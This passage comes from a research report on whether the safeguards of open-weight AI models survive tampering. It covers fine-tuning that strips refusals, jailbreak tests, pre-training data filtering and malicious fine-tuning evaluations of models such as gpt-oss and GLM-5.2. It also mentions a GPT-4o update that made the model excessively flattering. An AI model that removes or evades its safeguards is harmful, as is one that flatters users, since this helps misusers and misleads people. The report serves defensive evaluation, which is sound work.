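Partial resistance is also more useful when the provider keeps the weights. A company that offers hosted fine-tuning can limit the length of training and screen the data, so someone misusing the service may get only a short run with a few harmful examples hidden among harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues tested a similarly weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this setting, it cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only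 from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against full-strength tampering, the defences they tested left harmfulness at 0.82 or more.

Some defences may help honest users too. In TamperBench, a method called CRL made almost no difference to deliberate tampering, but it cut average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 when models were fine-tuned on harmless data. A firm that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't trying to remove its safeguards, so a modest defence can protect them from accidental damage even if it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

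Someone who wants to train a model in dangerous expertise may find it harder to get good examples than to pay for computing, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this is. The barrier should be higher if the model never learned the subject. Casper reports that leaving biological hazards out of the training data improved resistance to tampering about tenfold over earlier methods applied after pre-training.

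## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data work?

A hundred examples can undo refusal training because the same change to the model works for nearly every request, but no single change can supply knowledge the model lacks. If a subject consists of 10,000 facts (an invented number) and the model has never read any of them, a hundred examples will teach it a few hundred at most, and someone has to find the rest.

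This advantage shrinks if anyone can easily download the missing texts. It also depends on the filter finding nearly all the dangerous material among hundreds of millions of documents.

### Deep Ignorance

The tenfold improvement that Casper reports comes from the largest public experiment on language models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a stage with more instructional and specialist text.

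The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the pre-training data, go straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selects which of the rest to discard. Because the word search takes little computation and the classifier runs on so few documents, the whole process used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that discards every document with two or more of the listed words.

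O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, whose answers are harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A harder version never presented the options together, and instead measured which answer the model gave the highest probability. The table shows percentages of correct answers. Guessing would get about 25% on the two biothreat tests.

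| Filter | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They scored above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Unlike models trained with TAR, the filtered models kept their general ability.

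The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biothreat papers, and the filtered models substantially resisted this tampering for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The main alternative applied after pre-training was circuit breaking, which trains small add-ons to scramble a model's internal states when it processes dangerous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But it quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' biothreat scores.

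The resistance looks less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. They treat roughly 10,000 steps as what is needed to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

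The researchers hope that the cost of data will deter misuse. The biothreat papers they used for fine-tuning came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that a misuser might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get help from experts, but nobody has measured how good the data must be. As with refusals, if one person pays for the data and publishes the restored model, nobody else has to pay.

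### Limits of filtering

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put the relevant summary, which contained the answer, in the prompt. Filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented most of these answers, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An agent that can search the web can also find such text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could have run the same search, so the model adds less. It can still explain or combine what it finds, which may matter a great deal to a beginner.

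Filters also discard harmless documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98% of its target documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are targets, and the rest are harmless. The strict version of the filter removed 8.42% of all pre-training documents. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, but these benchmarks might miss damage to a narrow specialty such as vaccine research, whose literature uses many of the listed words.

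Training the model on false information worked no better than just leaving the facts out. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to rewrite the biothreat papers with errors, then added the results to the final stage of training. The false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they introduced the subject's vocabulary.

Filtering has worked less well on attitudes than on facts. Other researchers removed toxic text from pre-training data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information from a small number of documents to answer a technical question, but doesn't need such information to be abusive or to comply with a bad request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work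 better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) supports a related explanation. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. One of their filtered models learned to refuse them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other requests more often. The subject's unfamiliarity apparently helped the model distinguish medical questions from others. Toxic language gives no such signal, because insults consist of words that also appear in harmless text.

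### The gpt-oss result

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for text about weapons and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. They removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It didn't, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

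The most likely reason is that half the biology was still there. A model can learn a fact without reading every document that contains it. Partial removal achieved little in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). They tried filtering when only half the training data had labels, which left much of the unwanted material in. The model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

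The tests also differed. *Deep Ignorance* mostly measured recall of specialised facts, while OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which draws on general biology and reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that were alike except for the filtering, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. OpenAI may also have filtered weapons-related text for o4-mini, and if so, the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of those filters. OpenAI's result is good evidence that halving the biology data achieves little, but weak evidence that thoroughly removing a dangerous subject would achieve little too.

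Wallace and colleagues thought that if the missing half made so little difference, a misuser might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

### Biological models

Developers of biological models have relied on filtering more than on any other safeguard, because these models predict sequences and don't hold conversations in which they could refuse requests. In the best-known example, the developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

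*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as its main test case because the model's developers deliberately left dangerous material out of its training data. Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning could improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so this result can't show how much ability the exclusion removed or how much fine-tuning restored.

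Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison possible for proteins by training versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation with the measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model and 0.071 in the filtered one. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231). The filter therefore weakened predictions for viral proteins, as intended, and did so more in larger models, although most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses.

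The protection did not last, because further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing on the largest model. The cost rose with model size and could become a real obstacle for much larger models, though most biological models are small. The price of data might protect a language model, but it hardly matters here because most viral sequences are in public databases. The tests measure how well the models predict, and no accepted method converts such scores into a risk of harm.

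One response is to control access to the data, as Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for dual-use pathogen data in 2026. The ESM-2 results give this some support, since models trained without one group of viruses didn't learn much about it from the others. Controls on data about a few dangerous families might therefore reduce models' ability with those viruses without affecting most research. But they can do little about sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded, so they are more promising for new data, especially costly measurements of what particular mutations do. A company that keeps its weights private could also leave the knowledge out of the model and give approved users' models access to a restricted database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

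### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or discard a whole text, such as a town history with one paragraph about an epidemic. Rathi and Radford's method instead labels each token. The training program then either prevents the model from learning from the medical tokens or replaces them with a blank marker before they reach the model. To label billions of tokens with little compute, Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on examples they had labelled using a larger model's internal features.

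The models in this study had up to 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering with blank markers, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. When the two methods left models equally poor at medicine, token filtering did less damage to their performance in biology than document filtering did.

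Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal states on a chosen subject. At the largest model size, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage over unlearning was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models, compared filtering with a different method, and tested models on factual questions instead of on predicting text.

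Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to document filtering. Most of the time, their training program lowers the loss L on the filtered data as usual. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction, using some of the medical documents that the filter removed. In simplified form, the two updates are

θ ← θ − η ∇L(ordinary text)

θ ← θ + cη ∇L(medical text)

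where η is the step size and c sets the strength of the suppression (3 in the largest model and 5 in the others). Methods such as RepNoise also raise the loss on harmful text, but only after the model has learned the subject.

In a model with about 1 billion weights, it took 0.10 million tokens of medical fine-tuning, roughly the length of a novel, to overcome filtering alone. Overcoming token filtering took 0.23 million tokens, and overcoming suppression took 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. Suppression damaged performance in biology slightly more than filtering alone did.

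These quantities are all far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A small model can probably reach that point largely by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers, well before it can answer expert questions. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the number used in pre-training, so the attack still takes very little training.

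### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Labelling errors are a serious problem for any filter, because a model learns from the dangerous documents it misses. Shilov and colleagues try to reduce the effect of these errors with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as dangerous may change only this part, and text labelled as safe trains the rest to work without it. Unlabelled text can change the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

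Unlabelled dangerous text tends to affect mainly the reserved part of the model, since that part already responds most strongly to the subject. An experiment showed this with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the material to remove. The 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled taught the rest of the model only as much as 965,000 tokens would have taught an ordinary model. If a filter had missed the same 144 million tokens, they would have had their full effect.

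In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and used confinement to remove its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. It also took 92 million after strict filtering, which removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology, and 85 million after filtering that removed only biology. Confinement made the knowledge as hard to restore as strict filtering did and let the model keep more of the related sciences, but it made training about 5% to 6% less efficient.

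Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. A developer can switch each subject's modules on or off separately, so one training run yields 16 combinations, each of which would need its own run with filtering. Removing modules worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did much better than filtering. Its models predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtered models matched one 85% of the way through. However, Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped misuser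 to recover some of the knowledge.

Both methods require the developer to plan ahead. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts something similar with existing mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method, REX, adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them and then deletes them. Deletion alone left 30.5 to 36.6 points of performance on the biothreat questions in the rest of the model, which a separate cleanup removed. The knowledge had evidently spread well beyond the parts the developer could cut out, which makes preventing the spread more attractive.

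### Distillation after unlearning

A developer can also use a finished model to train a new one through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first apply ordinary unlearning to the teacher, so that it no longer shows the unwanted ability, and then train a student that starts with random weights to imitate it. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that remains in the teacher but no longer affects those outputs.

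The fresh start is essential. Lee and colleagues also took a model that already had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never encountered it. The outputs changed, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so their method, UNDO, starts with a copy of the teacher and partly scrambles its weights with noise. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge but leave more for the student to relearn.

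O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models with at most 500 million weights and no more than 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning, a twentieth of the number in *Deep Ignorance*. Distillation is already common in industry, so many developers could conveniently add an unlearning step before it. The combination would still need to be tested on models of a realistic size and against much longer fine-tuning.

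### Cyber skills

Filtering is least promising for computer security. An explanation of how a program mishandles an overlong input can help a programmer fix the flaw or an attacker exploit it. Leaving such explanations out would probably make a model worse at writing secure code, but keeping them in also teaches it about attacks.

Much of the skill of hacking also comes from ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do and run tests has most of what it needs to find security flaws, and no developer would remove programming from a general-purpose model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much. Their cybersecurity module performed well, but they trained and tested it on research papers about security and left general code in the main part of the model. They showed that they could remove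 knowledge of the security literature, but they didn't show that this made the model worse at breaking into a computer.

Missing cyber skills should also be easier to restore than missing biology knowledge, because a computer can set practice problems and check the answers. For its malicious fine-tuning test, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles in which the model tried out its own solutions. Someone with enough computing power could use this kind of practice and collect much less expert text than they would need for biology.

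## How can misuse after adaptation be tested before release?

Developers usually test the model they are about to release. For an open-weight model this can be badly misleading, because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores zero on it even if it could answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about 0% on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it always refused them. Wallace and colleagues report that it beat the expert reference score of roughly 20% after OpenAI's researchers trained it further.

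A score for the shipped model is therefore only a lower bound on what people could get out of its weights. Write S(θ) for the score of the released weights θ on a test of some dangerous ability, and A for the set of changes a misuser could afford to make, including no change at all. Then

worst case = max S(a(θ)) over all a in A ≥ S(θ)

In a malicious fine-tuning test, the developer tries some of the changes in A on its own model and takes the best result. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, calls this a crucial step before an open release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it necessary and say such tests give tighter upper bounds on the worst case. This slightly overstates what the tests show, because a misuser may still find a change that the developer didn't try.

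### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the test on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models it released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined a misuser with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This misuser could train an existing model much further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

The researchers used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist tasks with access to a web browser, because browsing had improved earlier models' scores on such tests. For computer security, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions and let it type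 commands, run security software and browse the web. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table summarises the results of OpenAI's own biology tests.

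| Test | Expert reference score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
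| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher |

The paper's summary that fine-tuned gpt-oss does worse than o3 fits these four tests better than four others run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On the SecureBio tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

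Fine-tuning hardly helped with hacking. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 or level with it. In simulated computer networks, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It also ignored the browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Repeated tries would have helped more than fine-tuning did, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that with 367 tries at each puzzle, the model would solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many tries, but someone breaking into a live system would risk discovery by doing so.

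The model o3 has quickly become outdated as a benchmark for hacking ability. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A developer that showed its model to be no better at hacking than o3 would now be meeting a very low standard.

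### The release decision and its reviewers

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or computer security even after this fine-tuning. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights, though OpenAI also weighs factors such as who might misuse a model and what safeguards exist.

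The comparison with other open models was uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. Fine-tuning the others would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller, so this doesn't undermine the claim that the release added little. But it makes the test a weaker measure of how dangerous the existing open models could already become. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their specialist training data was limited, that their agent software was fairly simple, and that someone misusing the model might gain more by training it on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

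METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. The changes included correcting a test that had overestimated performance and adding training aimed at the laboratory skill on which OpenAI's models were furthest behind experts.

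OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. So outsiders can see that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but can't tell how far either model was from a score that would have stopped the release.

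METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to the contents of an earlier draft, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

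### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

Most published tests of open-weight models involve no fine-tuning. A recent example is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI published it on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model, so the results came too late to affect the release.

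CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

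When CAISI then tested the safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past refusals) worked best. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building an attack step by step, with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

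CAISI states that it tested no versions of the model with its trained refusals removed, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only what prompting can achieve. Removing refusals may make little difference to the hacking results, because a model that never refuses to build an attack has no refusals to lose on that task. The score of 21.4% is therefore probably a fair estimate of the model's ability before anyone trains it to hack better. The biology results are much less informative, because CAISI measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. Neither these results nor the model's good scores on general science questions show what a version without refusals could do for someone planning an attack.

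Small choices about how to run a test can also change the result. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai supplied. If a few lines of instructions make that much difference on school competition problems, an outside tester could easily underestimate a skill when the developer has offered no such help.

### Scores at more than one budget

A malicious fine-tuning test can miss a risk if it uses only one budget. The table below uses invented numbers for two developers who test their models on a hazardous skill, where a score of 60% counts as dangerous.

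| Spent on fine-tuning | Model A, hazardous skill | Model B, hazardous skill | Model B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 15% | 70% |
| $100 | 44% | 18% | 70% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 27% | 69% |
| $10,000 | 52% | 55% | 68% |
| $100,000 | 53% | 72% | 67% |

Model A has nearly levelled off by $1,000, while model B becomes dangerous somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000 and stays almost as capable at everything else. If both developers stop testing at $1,000, however, model B looks much safer.

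In 2019, Carlini and others advised people testing image classifiers to plot an attack's success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps makes no difference. They noted that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues, who plotted such curves for fine-tuning, warn that the early points don't show what a short run could achieve, because their training program begins with very small updates and gradually increases them. To find out what an attacker could achieve with $100, a tester therefore has to plan a separate run for that budget.

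Money is only one of the axes. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures of a tampering attack, and a model may look resistant on one but not on another. Tse and colleagues add skill, and divide misusers into four levels:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks
- skilled developers, who can run standard fine-tuning on a single machine
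- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agent software around it
- well-resourced groups with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's

People with more resources can publish their results for those with fewer, so a developer can't dismiss an attack just because it is expensive. METR points out that OpenAI's test left out one such case. If a biology company with more resources than OpenAI's imagined misuser retrained gpt-oss for its own work and then published the new weights, it could unintentionally increase the danger.

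OpenAI's seven-figure budget was a sensible choice for finding the most capable model a misuser could produce, but testing at a single high budget doesn't show how many people could get close to that level. Wallace and colleagues partly answer this by attributing most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and adding the browsing tool. Many people can remove refusals cheaply, so a misuser with far less money could probably have got a good part of the gain.

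### Methods, tools and access

A test's results also depend on how the tester changes the model. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, though for hacking it also trained the model on worked solutions and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. Casper and colleagues note that people can also weaken safeguards by deleting some weights, storing the weights less precisely or merging two models, and that no test suite, including TamperBench, yet covers the full range. Trying every combination of method and settings would cost too much, so testers have to choose, and should report what they left out.

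The choice also affects developers' incentives. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, a developer could add superficial safeguards that do well against the expected attack. Such safeguards are less likely to pass if the tester is free to pick a different method.

Tools deserve particular attention because anyone can attach them later without training the model further. A model that makes many mistakes may still succeed if a program lets it check its work and try again. Several earlier studies that Wallace and colleagues cite improved hacking results by having a main agent keep track of the task and hand parts of it to other agents. OpenAI didn't test gpt-oss with such software. A budget for running the model is therefore as important as one for training it. METR asked OpenAI to show how scores changed with more computing during use, and OpenAI did so for one test. In that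 test, having many copies of the model vote on the answer brought no further improvement.

Outside testers can do much more with a model's weights than with ordinary chat access. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access because testing only a model's inputs and outputs can't show what happens when someone modifies it. Anyone can study an open-weight model this way once it is public, but by then the release can't be undone. To be useful, the testing has to happen in the weeks before release, and the developer has to give outsiders the weights and enough time and computing power to train the model themselves. METR's review of gpt-oss was valuable, but it was a check on OpenAI's method, and such a check can't reveal an attack that neither the developer nor the reviewer thought to run.

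### Improvement after release

A test before release can use only the methods that exist at the time. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot recall and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Better fine-tuning methods, agent software and public datasets will keep improving the downloaded copies.

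A cautious developer would therefore leave a margin between what its model can do in tests and what would be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to estimate how large it should be in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They surveyed ways of improving a finished model, including tools, better prompting and fine-tuning, and converted each into the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C does as well, once improved, as an ordinary model trained with compute C′, then the improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of

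g = C′ / C

Most of the improvements examined helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

To turn this into a margin, suppose that models become dangerous at a training compute of 10²⁶ operations (an invented figure) and that people will find improvements after release equivalent to a 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer should then publish only models trained with less than 10²⁶ / 20, or 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Multiplying the published gains from separate improvements could make the margin much too large, because improvements often overlap. Two improvements worth a factor of 5 each would be worth a factor of 25 together if they were independent, but less if they overlapped.

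Those estimates come from ordinary benchmarks and old models, and later results vary widely. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Muennighoff and others fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked examples and made it reason for longer, raising its score on a 30-problem mathematics exam from 8 to 17. OpenAI's efforts to make gpt-oss better at hacking achieved far less, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to the model's extensive earlier training in working as an agent. A model released with much of its ability still untapped seems to need a larger margin than one whose developer has already used the best available methods.

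This also makes it more useful for a developer to test with its strongest unpublished methods, as OpenAI did. Such a test can show some of what the public will be able to do later, but only until public methods match the developer's. It can't show what an entirely new kind of tool would make possible.

Tse and colleagues recommend a margin but don't give a number. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor its use. The size of the margin depends partly on how well society can cope, for instance on whether companies that make DNA check their orders. These are reasonable things to consider, but two developers could consider them all and still choose very different margins.

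They also recommend new tests whenever the developer makes a material change to the training data, the training method, the tools or the form of release. Once the weights are public, other people make the important changes, so the developer would also need to repeat the old test when someone publishes a much better way to adapt models. After a bad result, the developer couldn't take the weights back, but could warn the people who defend against misuse and be more cautious with the next model. The UK AI Security Institute adds that stopping downloads can at least slow a model's spread.

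### Which developers publish such tests

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. At least one other company has since reported such tests. Thinking Machines Lab released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026 after what it describes as a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes how the company used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do in biology, chemistry, nuclear and radiological matters, and hacking. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test for a smaller version.

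Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. One, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons-related science and hacking. The company concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. But it published no scores for the fine-tuned versions, so outsiders largely cannot check the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues gave readers much more to check, including charts of scores before and after fine-tuning and a list of the test's weaknesses.

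CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Five months after GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai staff co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which says developers should treat fine-tuning tests as necessary. Z.ai evaluated a later model, GLM-5.3, before publishing its weights, but the framework's short account of that release doesn't mention a fine-tuning test.

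Written policies still leave much to developers' discretion. The framework by Tse and colleagues makes recommendations to the industry, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them. OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, a principle it had just followed. Thinking Machines Lab says that robust safety testing must be part of its release process and that it wants to know what happens when someone removes the guardrails. It has not yet decided what evidence should be enough to allow a release, but has promised a more detailed policy that will include conditions for stopping one.

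## What can developers and hosting platforms control through access?

A developer whose tests suggest that a model could become dangerous after fine-tuning has options between publishing the weights and withholding the model entirely. It can let people use the model without giving them the weights, let them fine-tune it on its own servers, or give the weights only to selected users. The more access it gives, the less it can do if something goes wrong.

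### From private use to free download

Developers used to discuss access mostly as a question of what to publish. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that holding back selected information works badly for a dual-use technology, because anyone who knows enough to use it for good also knows enough to misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully.

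Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which a model's owner lets people use the model without giving them the file. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting round those limits by altering the model or building their own version. Refusal training is a use control, but if a model's weights are open, almost nothing stops people from removing it.

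One early example was a face recognition feature in Google's cloud service that recognised only a fixed set of celebrities. Google limited who could use it, and customers couldn't add other faces because they never received the model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. At the last level, the training data and code are also public. A developer can restrict hosted, interface or download access to approved people. The table adapts this scale to misuse.

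| Form of access | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private use by its own staff | All use | All use | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Requests to its servers | Requests and answers | Single answers, accounts or the whole service | Access, but not answers already given |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training data, the new model and its use | Training runs, new models and accounts | Access to any adapted model |
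| Download by approved people | Who applied, and for what stated purpose | Further approvals | Almost nothing |
| Download by anyone | Download counts and whatever users publish | Downloads from its own page | Nothing |

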